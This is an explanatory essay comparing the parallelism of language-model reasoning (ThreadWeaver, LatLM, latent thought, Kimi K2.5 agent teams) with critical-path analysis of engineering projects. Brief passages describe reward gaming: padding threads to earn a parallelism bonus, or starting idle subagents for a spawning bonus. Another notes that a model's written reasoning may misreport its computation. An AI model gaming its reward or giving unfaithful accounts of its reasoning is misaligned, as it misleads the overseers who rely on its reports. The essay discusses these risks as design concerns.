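A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time. It chooses each token with a forward pass, which runs the text so far through all its layers. It cannot start a pass until it has every earlier token, so the tokens form a single chain. In 17 × 23 + 41 × 12, for example, neither product depends on the other, so two people could calculate them at the same time, but the model writes out one and then the other. Its critical path includes every token it writes, even if many of the steps are independent.

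A language model needs far fewer successive steps to read a text than to write one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) describes a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. During training the whole text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens together in 96 successive steps, one per layer. To write a text of that length, it needs 96 successive steps for each token, or more than three million in total.

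### Graph size and graph depth

Reasoning in written steps is called chain of thought. The alternative is latent thought, in which a model keeps intermediate results in its internal numbers. One version is the looped transformer. It takes a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and feeds its output back in as input as many times as necessary before the model writes an answer.

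Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, study problems with a known dependency graph, in which each node is an input or a simple function of earlier nodes. They prove that chain of thought can solve such a problem in a number of steps proportional to the graph's node count. At each step the model looks up the values it needs in the text so far, applies the function and writes down the result. A looped transformer can solve the same problem in a number of iterations proportional to the graph's depth, because its internal state holds many results at once and each iteration can compute every node whose inputs are ready. For the tree that adds 1,024 numbers, this means about 1,023 written steps or about ten iterations.

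The proof assumes that the graph's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and that a small neural network can approximate each node's function. It allows a different model for each input length. The looped transformer needs more parameters as the graph grows, much as a parallel computer needs more processors for a wider job.

Xu and Sato also count one iteration as equal to one written step. An iteration involves far more arithmetic, but they argue that it takes about as long, because a chip that writes one token at a time spends much of its time fetching data from memory. This can be true only while the chip has spare capacity.

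These results show how many steps are enough, but fewer may do, because a model may compute several nodes in one forward pass, as when it writes 391 for 17 × 23 without any working. Xu and Sato prove a limit on chain of thought, but only when the number of steps grows no faster than a power of log n, where n is the input length. TCᵏ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)ᵏ, with gates that can also take a majority vote over many inputs. A looped transformer with about (log n)ᵏ iterations can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. Chain of thought with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, because a circuit of constant depth can reproduce any log n consecutive steps.

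Chain of thought is therefore strictly weaker here if TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ differ. Most theorists believe they do, but Xu and Sato have to assume it. The guaranteed gap is a factor of log n in circuit depth, much less than the gap between 1,023 and ten.

Xu and Sato tested whether trained models behave this way by trying both methods on four tasks with shallow graphs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

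| Task | Looped, 8 iterations | Written, 8 steps | Written, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a sequence of group elements | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Deciding whether a path links two points | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, chain of thought can run randomised methods, such as estimating how many solutions a formula has by sampling. The internal steps of latent thought are deterministic, so it cannot match this if another unproved assumption holds.

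### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Looping saves time only when the depth of the problem's graph is much smaller than its size. Liu and colleagues argue that many important problems have no such graph. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress in reasoning, in decision making and in modelling systems that change over time requires more successive steps, not just more parallel computation.

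They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, the union of the classes TCᵏ. TC equals NC, because a shallow tree of ordinary gates can replace a majority gate. Their assumption that TC differs from P is therefore the same as the conjecture that NC differs from P.

Part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Earlier researchers had proved that a fixed-size transformer run for a fixed number of forward passes can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class for circuits of constant depth. Liu and colleagues prove a similar limit for diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise from it over many steps. If the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, the whole model can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with unlimited steps run one after another. The theorem applies only when the network is well trained and the output's size doesn't grow with the problem.

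Liu and colleagues rely on the conjecture when they name problems that are inherently serial. Predicting the state of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by one simple rule, can be P-complete, and so can predicting the paths of colliding particles. The paper describes today's parallel models as "provably incapable" of solving such problems in general, but the proof depends on the conjecture, as does a new theorem about decision problems in which even approximately optimal choices are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction between serial and parallel problems would fail if TC equalled P.

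Liu and colleagues extrapolate when they conclude that answering mathematical questions is probably inherently serial, and that this probably extends to competition problems. They reason from school word problems, where a solver can work through a dependency graph of quantities in order. This resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete. The resemblance isn't enough to support the conclusion, because some arithmetic circuits are easy to parallelize. Adding 1,024 numbers, for example, takes only ten parallel steps. The word problems would have to include deep circuits that can't be rearranged into shallower ones, and real school problems are short.

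They also cite experiments in which one long chain of thought beat majority voting with the same number of tokens on four mathematics benchmarks. In majority voting, a model writes many complete solutions and picks the most common answer. This is a weak form of parallelism because each solution works through the whole problem instead of part of it. The experiments show that repeating a short attempt is a poor substitute for a longer one, but not how much a team could shorten the longer one by dividing up its steps.

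Liu and colleagues also note that typical cases and approximate answers may be easier to parallelise. For problems outside P, they expect the amount of computation to matter more than its order. This may well be true of the search for a hard proof, and large teams are well suited to searching. Liu and colleagues call for tests of real tasks with different mixtures of serial and parallel computation.

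### Following a graph that designers wrote

In some applications, people can write down the dependency graph in advance. Gu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) for models that describe a traffic scene before choosing how to drive. Their system, FastDriveCoT, fills in a form of 300 to 500 tokens, with fields such as the weather, the lanes and the traffic signs. The summary of traffic rules depends on the signs and the traffic lights, but the weather and the road condition don't depend on each other. The model first lists up to four important objects, such as pedestrians, and then describes them at the same time.

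The program counts each field's unfinished prerequisites. Every forward pass adds one token to each field whose count is zero. When a field is complete, the program lowers the count of every field that has it as a prerequisite. This is a greedy schedule with enough workers for every ready task, so the number of passes equals the span, measured in tokens. While writing a field, the model has access only to the fixed parts of the form and that field's direct and indirect prerequisites.

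FastDriveCoT generated the reasoning 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the same models generating one token at a time. For the smallest model, the time fell from 9.2 seconds to 2.2. Across the test scenes, generation time rose linearly with the number of tokens on the critical path. The speedup was only slightly below the average parallelism, which is the average number of tokens per pass, so average parallelism predicts the speedup well here.

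The whole process, including the choice of a route, became only 1.9 to 3.1 times as fast, because the later stages still ran in sequence. Even the fastest version took 2.7 seconds, while a self-driving car often has to update its decisions ten times a second. The driving plans were mostly as good as before, but in one of the four set-ups the error in the predicted path over three seconds rose from 0.56 to 0.72. Without any reasoning, the error was 0.84.

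### Teaching a model to find independent steps

Most problems do not come with a dependency graph. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to look for independent steps as it solves a mathematics problem. They started from solutions that the model had written in sequence, and had GPT-5 divide each one into steps and mark where one step used a result or an insight from another. Neighbouring steps with no dependency between them became parallel threads. GPT-5 then removed phrases that referred to a parallel thread, and wrote a short outline of each thread using only what came before the split.

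Lian and colleagues trained the model on 959 of these examples, then on 17,491 of its own correct parallel solutions. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers and added a small bonus for parallelism.

When the trained model finds a place to divide the work, it writes an outline for each part. A separate program then sends the model one request per outline, and the model writes the resulting threads in parallel. It writes each thread without access to the others, and threads cannot split again. The program joins the finished threads into one text, and the model continues from there.

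Even in the solutions that GPT-5 had marked, parallelism could save little time. About 77% of the tokens were in parallel blocks, but the longest chain was only 26% shorter than the total token count. The other 23% had to run in sequence, blocks averaged only 2.6 threads, and each block lasts as long as its longest thread.

### How needless work inflates parallelism

A system can raise its average parallelism by adding useless work. Suppose a model writes a solution of 10,000 tokens while nine other copies write the same solution. The total is 100,000 tokens and the longest chain is 10,000, so the average parallelism is ten. The answer arrives no sooner than it would with one copy.

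Something like this happened on a small scale with ThreadWeaver. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its total output was on average 1.18 times as long as its longest chain, yet it was only 1.03 times as fast as a sequential version of the model with comparable training. ThreadWeaver wrote 27,300 tokens per problem where the sequential model wrote 24,600, so the extra text offset most of the gain from parallelism. Lian and colleagues attribute the gap to the outlines and to threads that repeat each other's work. For instance, when the model had to count the zeros at the end of 42!, one thread should have done the calculation and the other should have checked the method on smaller numbers, but both threads did both.

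The reward could encourage such repetition because the bonus rises with the share of tokens outside the longest chain, and padding the shorter threads increases that share. Lian and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the model had learned to exploit the bonus this way. They had kept the bonus small and limited each solution to 40,000 tokens.

Comparing the longest chain with a sequential run avoids this problem, but only if the sequential run is a good one. On Minerva Math, ThreadWeaver was 1.53 times as fast as the sequential model, even though its total output was only 1.14 times as long as its longest chain. Most of the gain came from writing fewer tokens in total, 8,400 compared with the sequential model's 10,600. ThreadWeaver can also write its threads one after another, which would already beat the sequential model on this benchmark. The last column of the table therefore divides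 the shorter of the two sequential lengths by the longest chain. It uses average lengths, while the two columns before it are averages over individual problems.

| Benchmark | Sequential model (tokens) | ThreadWeaver, total | ThreadWeaver, longest chain | Total relative to longest chain | Speedup over sequential model | Speedup over shorter sequential run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19,400 | 21,100 | 16,900 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
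| AIME 2025 | 24,600 | 27,300 | 24,000 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| AMC 2023 | 13,800 | 15,000 | 12,000 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| MATH500 | 7,200 | 7,700 | 6,400 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Minerva Math | 10,600 | 8,400 | 7,300 | 1.14 | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| OlympiadBench | 15,200 | 15,500 | 12,800 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.19 |

By this measure, parallelism made the model between 3% and 19% faster. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 71.9% against 72.2%. Actual time fell by a similar amount. On 50 problems, spreading the threads over four chips instead of one cut the average time from 162 seconds to 142.

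These figures may understate how much parallelism mathematical reasoning allows. GPT-5 could group only neighbouring steps, and a model that learned from sequential solutions may keep their order even where another approach would let more of the work run in parallel. Some problems had much higher speedups, up to 3.56.

The choice of baseline also matters for AsyncThink, a 2025 method from Microsoft in which a model acting as organiser hands subproblems to workers and merges their results. Its developers reported 28% lower latency than with parallel thinking, where a model writes several complete solutions at once. Parallel thinking has to wait for the longest solution, so it can be slower than a single sequential run, and AsyncThink's gain over a single run may be smaller than 28%.

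### Letting each line wait when it needs to

A model can also run lines of text in parallel without drawing a graph, using its uncertainty instead of arrows to decide when a line should wait for the others. *LatLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges the text in a grid with one line per row. In each round the model predicts the next token of every line that is free to continue, and no line may get further along than the line above it. The model writes the token only if it is confident. Otherwise the line waits and the model tries again in the next round, when the other lines have more text.

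An earlier system, LCLM, advances every line in every round whether or not it is ready. In one example, a line must repeat the result of the line above. A fixed schedule reaches that point three rounds before the result exists, so the model writes 5 instead of 7 and gets the final answer wrong. When lines can wait, the same model gets the answer right but takes 20 rounds instead of 14. Writing one token at a time takes 41 rounds.

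| Task | Sequential model | LCLM, fixed schedule | LatLM, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing independent records | 130 rounds, 100% correct | 33 rounds, 99.8% | 33 rounds, 100% |
| Independent additions | 129 rounds, 100% | 34 rounds, 94.8% | 53 rounds, 98.2% |
| Chains with some dependent lines | 64.8 rounds, 100% | 25.6 rounds, 78.5% | 28.9 rounds, 96.5% |

The choice of which lines to hold back matters. When Zhang and colleagues held back lines at random on the mixed chains, LatLM took 38.1 rounds and got only 27% right.

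In chains where every line depends on the one before, LatLM stayed accurate but wrote only about one token per round. A perfect scheduler would have needed 60% to 80% as many rounds as sequential writing, because it could write the formulaic start of each line early. Counting LatLM's rounds would therefore overstate the span of these problems.

Reducing the number of rounds doesn't reduce the time in the same proportion. With a single request, LatLM took 2.54 milliseconds per token, against 3.59 for the sequential model, a speedup of 1.41. A chip handling 1,024 requests at once has little spare capacity, so a round of LatLM takes about twice as long as a sequential step, even with Zhang and colleagues' most efficient method. LatLM then has to produce at least two tokens per round to save any time. A company that runs millions of agents would presumably keep its chips full, so it would gain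 less from this kind of parallelism than a single user with an idle chip.

These models are also small, with 482 million parameters, and were trained separately for each task. It is unclear whether uncertainty would be as good a guide in long, open-ended reasoning. Even on these tasks, the model was sometimes confident when it copied a wrong value.

### Whether the text shows what the answer depended on

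GPT-5's arrows in the ThreadWeaver data connect written steps, and may not show what the model's answer depended on. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Think with DAGs* that a model's explanation may be incomplete, or may come after the model has settled on an answer, so the text alone is not a reliable account of the computation. A graph drawn from the text can be too shallow if the model did steps it didn't write down, or too deep if it wrote steps the answer didn't need.

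Zhong and colleagues looked for the graph inside the model instead. They took logic puzzles, school mathematics problems and programming tasks with known solutions, and turned each solution into a dependency graph. They gave a model the problem and only one statement from the solution, and recorded the model's internal numbers. They trained simple formulas, called probes, to predict from these numbers how deep the statement lies in the graph, how far apart two statements are and whether an arrow connects them.

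On the logic puzzles, the probes recovered much of the graph, most accurately from the middle layers of the 14-billion-parameter model. They did far worse when the model saw the statement without the problem, so the statement's wording alone doesn't explain the result. As the model wrote its reasoning, the recovered graph became more accurate in runs that ended with a correct answer but changed little in runs that ended with a wrong one.

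These are graphs of the reference solution, though. If the model reached the answer by another route, the probes would still test for the reference route. A network can also contain information it doesn't use. To test for use, Zhong and colleagues adjusted the internal numbers of a smaller model so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the correct graph, and some wrong answers became right. This is evidence that the model uses the structure, but it doesn't identify the chain of steps behind a particular answer, so it can't be used to calculate a span.

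Changing one written step at a time is a more direct test. When Zhang and colleagues planted a wrong value in one line with LatLM, the line that depended on it copied the wrong value, which confirms a real arrow between the two. Researchers could alter each intermediate result in a longer solution in turn and let the model rewrite only what follows. They would keep the arrows from each altered step to the steps that change, and the longest chain of those arrows would estimate depth better than the length of the text does. The test would miss some dependencies, because a model with two routes to the same result may not change its answer when only one of them breaks.

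## Critical paths in engineering projects

Engineers usually draw a project's dependency graph before the work begins, because they need it to order materials and hire crews. They also estimate how long each task will take, so anyone with the plan can compute its span as well as its depth. Many projects have records of how long the work actually took.

### Two planning methods from the 1950s

The critical path method came from the chemical company DuPont, which began to study computer planning of engineering projects in late 1956. Until then, each department had made its own schedule from rough totals for past projects. Kelley and Walker put every department's tasks into one graph, so managers could see which delays would hold up the whole project. They designed the method mainly for work whose durations engineers could estimate fairly well, such as building a chemical plant.

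The U.S. Navy developed PERT, the program evaluation and review technique, for the Polaris missile, which involved about 3,000 contractors and agencies. The U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) dates the start of the project to 27 January 1958. Its purpose, according to Malcolm and colleagues (1959), in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, was to judge progress, test whether existing schedules were valid and estimate the effect of proposed changes. Much of the work was research, so durations were uncertain. The people responsible for each task gave an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration, and PERT combined them into an expected one:

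(optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic)/6

Both methods go through the graph twice. The forward pass is the longest-path procedure that gave the earliest dates for the eight-task project. The backward pass starts from the end of the project and finds the latest day on which each task can finish without delaying the whole:

latest finish(task) = the smallest value of latest finish(next task) − duration(next task)

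where the next tasks are those that wait for this one. Slack is the latest finish minus the earliest finish.

In the eight-task project, H must finish by day 19 and takes three days, so F and G must finish by day 16. G can finish as early as day 8, which gives it eight days of slack. F takes eight days, so E must finish by day 8. E takes one day, so B, C and D must finish by day 7. C can finish as early as day 5, so it has two days of slack, while D cannot finish before day 7 and has none.

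Tasks on the same chain share their slack. If G were split into two consecutive three-day tasks, each would have eight days of slack, but the second would become critical if the first slipped by eight days. Kelley and Walker therefore also calculated free slack, which is how long a task can slip without delaying the earliest start of any other task. The first task would have no free slack and the second would have eight days.

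DuPont first tested the method on plans for a $10 million chemical plant and found that only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and the company's ordinary schedulers had missed three of them. DuPont didn't use the new schedule to run the project, so the test didn't measure how much time it would have saved.

In a test at DuPont's Louisville works, the average maintenance shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, which Kelley and Walker credit mainly to better analysis. They expected faster work on critical jobs to bring it down to 78. They report no comparison plant, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention.

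Slack also helps when workers are scarce. One schedule needed 27 mechanics at once, but only eight were available. Rescheduling the jobs for eight mechanics lengthened the project by only about 20%, presumably because many of the jobs could wait.

### Paying to shorten tasks

Kelley and Walker gave each task a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a "crash" duration, the shortest possible. They usually assumed that each day cut from a given task costs the same amount. A computer program starts with every task at its normal duration, then repeatedly shortens every critical path by speeding up whichever set of tasks adds the least cost.

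Suppose that in the eight-task project, saving a day costs $1,000 on D, $1,500 on B, $2,000 on C and $3,000 on F, and nobody can shorten the other tasks. The first three days saved cost steadily more:

| Project length (days) | Tasks to shorten by a day | Cost of that day |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | D | $1,000 |
| 17 | B and D | $2,500 |
| 16 | F | $3,000 |

Once the project is down to 17 days, B, C and D all finish on day 5. Saving another day there would mean shortening all three, which would cost $4,500, so shortening F is cheaper.

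When a team shortens tasks a day at a time like this, the old critical path stays critical and other paths become critical too. A large improvement to one task can instead move the critical path to other tasks. A new tool that cut D from five days to one would shorten the project by only a day, because B has only one day of slack and would replace D on the critical path.

For the chemical plant, the program found a schedule two months shorter than the authorised one at no extra cost. Saving another two months would add 1% to direct costs. Kelley and Walker suggest that the first two months may have been padding in the original estimate. The next two cost little because few jobs needed speeding up. They thought a manager without the graph would probably have tried to speed up every job and quoted a price many times higher.

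### Why PERT underestimates

PERT adds the expected durations along the longest chain. The resulting date is too early wherever parallel branches merge, because the next task has to wait for the slowest branch.

Suppose two independent tasks run in parallel, and each is equally likely to take four or six days. Each averages five days, so the PERT estimate for finishing both is five days. But both finish on day 4 only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the later one finishes on day 6, so the average is 5.5 days. With ten such tasks, the chance that all finish on day 4 is 1 in 1,024, and the average is almost six days.

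Kelley and Walker pointed out this bias in 1959. They proposed using the full range of possible durations for each task instead of its average, but thought planners would find the data hard to get.

In this example the bias cannot exceed one day, because no task takes more than six days. Rare long delays are much more serious in a large project. The last column of the table is for tasks that normally take five days but have one chance in 1,000 of taking 50 days.

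| Parallel tasks | Average finish if each takes 4 or 6 days | Average finish if each has a 0.1% chance of taking 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 33.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 50.0 |

With thousands of parallel branches, the finish date therefore depends mostly on the worst delays, which planners know least about. PERT would still predict about five days in every row.

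These figures assume that delays are independent. If one storm delays every branch, the last branch may be no later than the rest. Duplicating the work is a good remedy for independent delays. If two teams attempt each of the 1,000 tasks and the project uses whichever result comes first, the average falls from 33.5 days to just over five, but the teams do almost everything twice. A project that can go ahead without its slowest branches avoids most of the delay with less extra work. This is often possible in research, where a team can carry on without a few of its experiments, but not in building a bridge, which needs all of its parts.

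Evidence from real projects agrees with this account. *Critical Duration Index* (González-Cruz, Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that construction tasks take about as long as planned on average, and that about half finish late. If a project has j independent branches of equal length, the chance that all of them finish on time is then 1/2ʲ. The paper estimates the number of branches that matter by subtracting each task's slack from its duration, adding up the positive results and dividing by the planned length of the project. For the eight-task project this gives 23/19, or about 1.2.

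They then simulated 4,100 artificial projects and found that, with task durations as variable as in real construction, average project length was close to

planned length × (1 + ln(index)/3)

A project with an index of 3 thus takes on average 37% longer than planned, even though no individual estimate is biased. Across 108 real projects, this formula accounted for about 80% of the variation in the ratio of actual to planned length. For a compressor station in Zelzate with an index of 7.7, the formula predicts that the project would take 68% longer than planned, and it took 62% longer.

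Projects with many near-critical branches may also be harder to coordinate, so merging may not explain the whole effect. The simulated projects had only 30 tasks each, so applying the formula to thousands of branches would be a guess.

### How parallel real projects are

The serial-parallel indicator, which Vanhoucke and colleagues use to describe projects, is

(number of tasks on the longest chain − 1)/(total number of tasks − 1)

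The indicator is 0 if all the tasks can run at once and 1 if they form a single chain. The eight-task project has five tasks on its longest chains, so its indicator is 4/7, or 0.57.

González-Cruz and colleagues report that most construction projects lie between about 0.2 and 0.8. If all tasks took equally long, average parallelism would be the total number of tasks divided by the number on the longest chain. For a project with 100 tasks, the indicator converts as follows:

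| Serial-parallel indicator | Tasks on the longest chain | Average parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 41 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 or 51 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 1.2 |

The best-known collection of real projects is the database that Batselier and Vanhoucke (2015) created in *Construction and evaluation framework for a real-life project database*. When it held 51 projects, from construction, computing, event management and other fields, they classified those with a serial/parallel indicator below 0.4 as parallel and those above 0.6 as serial in *Project Regularity*. They chose these boundaries to keep the three groups similar in size, so roughly a third of the projects were between 0.4 and 0.6, with a third on either side. This suggests that a typical project had an average parallelism of about two.

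*A matrix-based flexible multi-level project planning library and indicators* (Kosztyán, Novák and colleagues, 2022) found that the real projects it examined covered a wider range of this indicator than any of the artificial sets. The averages may differ less. *Exploring network-level indicators for project analysis* (Kosztyán, 2026) compared 133 real projects with 240 artificial ones and found almost the same average indicator in both groups.

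Average parallelism measures how many tasks can overlap, but the number of useful workers also depends on how many people can share a task. A project with an average parallelism of two may have work for more than two people, because a task that occupies a crew of 20 still counts as one task.

The indicator also depends on how finely the planner divides the work. If the planner of the eight-task project replaced F with eight successive one-day tasks, there would be 15 tasks, with 12 on the longest chain. The indicator would rise from 0.57 to 0.79, although the work, the span and the average parallelism of 1.7 would not change. Dividing tasks into parts that can run in parallel lowers the indicator. If the planner split each of the original eight tasks into two independent halves, the indicator would fall to 4/15, or 0.27, and the span would fall by half.

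Planners choose the level of detail to suit their needs. The jobs in DuPont's first test cost between $50 and $50,000 each. A later project had more than 2,200 jobs, and the planners merged some to reduce the total to 1,600 because the computer program couldn't handle more.

Real plans may also contain arrows that the work doesn't require. If three jobs need the same crew, a planner may schedule them one after another. Kelley and Walker advised against this because it hides the other possible orders. If planners do it anyway, the graph shows how parallel the project is with its present staff, and a larger staff could do more at once.

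González-Cruz and colleagues' index avoids the problem of task counts because it uses durations. It usually underestimates average parallelism, since subtracting slack can only reduce the total. The index is 1.1 for a house, 1.4 for a wind farm and 5.2 for a cattle barn. Someone could calculate average parallelism directly from the public database by dividing each project's total task duration by its planned length, after removing summary entries and any waiting time between tasks.

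Even then, the answer would apply to plans that managers had made for a budget and staff of ordinary size. Vanhoucke warns in The Measurable News (2016) that records of actual progress include managers' attempts to get late projects back on schedule, usually without identifying them. A branch that would have delayed the project may look harmless because a manager moved people to it in time.

### When finished tasks have to be repeated

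Design work often has loops, which a dependency graph does not allow. On an electric bicycle, a heavier battery needs a stronger frame, and a heavier frame needs a larger battery. Whichever the engineers design first, they may have to revise it once they know more about the other.

A design structure matrix can record such loops in a table with one row and one column for each task. A mark means that the row's task needs information from the column's task. If the tasks are in a workable order, every mark is below the diagonal, because each task needs only earlier ones. (Some engineers swap rows and columns, which puts the marks above it.) Kosztyán and colleagues could arrange every plan in their collection this way, because none contained a loop. The bicycle's matrix has a mark on each side of the diagonal, whatever the order of the tasks.

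In *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* (1997), Robert Smith and Steven Eppinger replaced the marks with numbers that say how much rework one task causes in another. Suppose that the frame and the battery each take ten days to design. Redesigning the whole battery means redoing 40% of the frame, and redesigning the whole frame means redoing 50% of the battery:

| | Frame | Battery |
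|---|---|---|
| Frame | | 0.4 |
| Battery | 0.5 | |

Two engineers start together and exchange results at the end of each pass. After the first pass, the frame needs four more days and the battery five. Those changes cause two further days of work on each, and so on:

| Pass | Frame (days) | Battery (days) | Length of pass (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
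| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| All later passes | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 17.5 | 18.75 | 18.75 |

The totals also follow from two equations. If f and b are the total amounts of work on the frame and the battery, as multiples of the first pass, then

f = 1 + 0.4b

b = 1 + 0.5f

so f = 1.75 and b = 1.875. For larger projects, Smith and Eppinger do the same calculation with matrices. If A is the matrix of rework fractions and u is a column of ones, the total work is (I − A)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix. They applied the model to the design of a car's brake system, to find the groups of tasks that cause the most repetition.

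Treating each pass as a new task removes the loops, so the usual definitions of work and span apply. The bicycle takes 36.25 days of work and has a span of 18.75 days, compared with 20 and 10 days if nothing had to be repeated. More engineers might shorten each pass, but the passes would still have to follow one another.

The engineers could also take turns, with the battery designer waiting for the first version of the frame. With the same percentages, they would finish in 27.5 days and do 27.5 days of work in total. Starting together is a form of speculation, and here it saves 8.75 days but adds 8.75 days of work.

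Engineers repeat much more work when their tasks depend strongly on each other. If both percentages were 90%, two engineers starting together would need 100 days, and at 100% they would never finish. They can avoid this repetition by agreeing on a maximum battery weight at the start, much as mathematicians state a lemma before anyone has proved it. Both designs could then be ready in ten days, though the bicycle might be heavier than necessary.

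The percentages are hard to know in advance, and they may not stay constant, because engineers often repeat a task faster than they did it the first time. The model also assumes that each pass reveals the need for the next. But engineers discover some errors only when a prototype fails a test, and then they have to repeat much of the earlier chain.

### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He admitted that this was an oversimplification, but argued that newcomers need training, which takes up the time of people who already know the project, and that a larger team has to communicate more.

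Training alone can delay a project if newcomers join too late. Suppose ten programmers have 20 days of work left, all of which can be shared. Five newcomers join. For the first ten days they produce nothing, and each takes up half of one programmer's time. The team completes 75 of the 200 person-days of work in that period, and all 15 people then finish the rest in 8.3 days. The project ends after 18.3 days instead of 20. If the newcomers had joined with only ten days left, finishing would have taken 11.7 days. In this example, newcomers delay the project if they join with less than 15 days left.

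Communication adds work. Ten people form 45 pairs and 15 people form 105, so if everyone has to keep in touch with everyone else, a 50% larger team has more than twice as many links. Organising the 15 people into three groups of five, each with one person who talks to the other groups, reduces the number of links to 33.

Tarek Abdel-Hamid tested Brooks's law in *The Dynamics of Software Project Staffing* (1989) with a computer simulation of a software project. Adding people to the late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. This supports Brooks's argument about training and communication more than it supports his law, though the result depends on the overheads built into the simulation.

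Studies of open-source software conflict on how team size affects productivity. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), examined 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. In 2014, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi reported that output grew faster than the number of contributors. The studies measured output differently, and neither tests Brooks's law directly, because people may join a project when it is already going well. A direct test would add people to randomly chosen late projects and compare them with the rest.

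Crowding has a similar effect in construction. When Kelley and Walker's team estimated the cost of shortening a job, they allowed for larger crews getting in each other's way. The plant's ordinary schedulers had planned to bring in workers faster than the site could hold them, so managers had to cut the numbers back after work began.

The span therefore does not cause the delay Brooks described, because extra people can lengthen the span only by adding tasks to the critical path or slowing down the people working on it. In the programming example, newcomers who learned without taking up anyone's time would never make the project later. AI agents that write software can learn some of what they need this way, by reading the code and its documentation, but they still have to coordinate their changes.

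## Measured speedups from teams of AI agents

A single model can write several lines of reasoning at once, but a team of agents can also divide up work that requires tools, such as searching the web or testing a program. Usually one agent, the orchestrator, decides which parts of the task don't depend on one another and starts a subagent for each part, with written instructions. The subagents work at the same time, without access to one another's text, and each sends back a short report. The orchestrator then merges the reports into an answer or starts more subagents to follow them up.

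*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists five decisions an orchestrator has to learn: when to start a subagent, which subagent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. The survey found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. This matters for speed because each unnecessary round of follow-up work lengthens the longest chain of dependent steps.

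### Critical steps

Kimi K2.5 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can direct up to 100 subagents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), measures the length of a run in critical steps, where a step is one action, such as a web search. The run consists of stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, and if it starts a group of subagents, the stage lasts until the slowest one has finished. The definition is

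critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

Suppose an orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents, which take 10, 12, 14 and 40 steps, and then one step to write the answer. The run has 78 steps in total but only 42 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the longest task into two independent halves, the number of critical steps falls to 22. If it instead starts ten more subagents that take 14 steps each, the total rises to 218 but the number of critical steps stays at 42.

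Critical steps can overstate the span, because the orchestrator waits for a whole group of subagents to finish before it continues. Suppose one subagent takes 10 steps and its follow-up task takes 40, while another subagent takes 40 steps and its follow-up takes 10. Each chain has 50 steps, but the two stages take 40 steps each, or 80 in total. The measure also treats each subagent's steps as a single chain, even if some of them could have run in parallel. A log alone isn't enough to tell whether they could have, because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *GRADE*, it records the order of an agent's steps but not what each step relied on.

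Moonshot trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning and kept the subagents fixed. Orchestrators tend to revert to doing everything themselves, so the reward included a bonus for starting subagents. That bonus alone could teach the model to start many subagents with little to do, so the reward also included a bonus for subtasks that subagents completed. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training. The limit on run length counted critical steps, so extra subagents saved steps only when they shortened the longest branch.

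### Kimi K2.5's speedups

Moonshot tested the system on WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents collect many facts from the web to fill in a table. The score combines the share of entries that are correct with the share of required entries that the agents found. The team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 units to more than 7, while the team's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. Work-span analysis predicts this if the entries are mostly independent, because filling in more of the table then adds work but hardly lengthens the longest chain of dependent steps.

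Comparing the two at the same score is a good method, since a team could otherwise look fast by giving poor answers. It is less clear whether Moonshot measured time or counted steps. The technical report describes the result as execution time, but according to the announcement on Kimi's website, critical steps fell by a factor of 3 to 4.5, "translating to" a speedup of up to 4.5 in real time. Steps take different amounts of time, so a reduction in critical steps need not produce an equal speedup. The announcement also reports that running time fell by 80% in internal tests, which would be a fivefold speedup.

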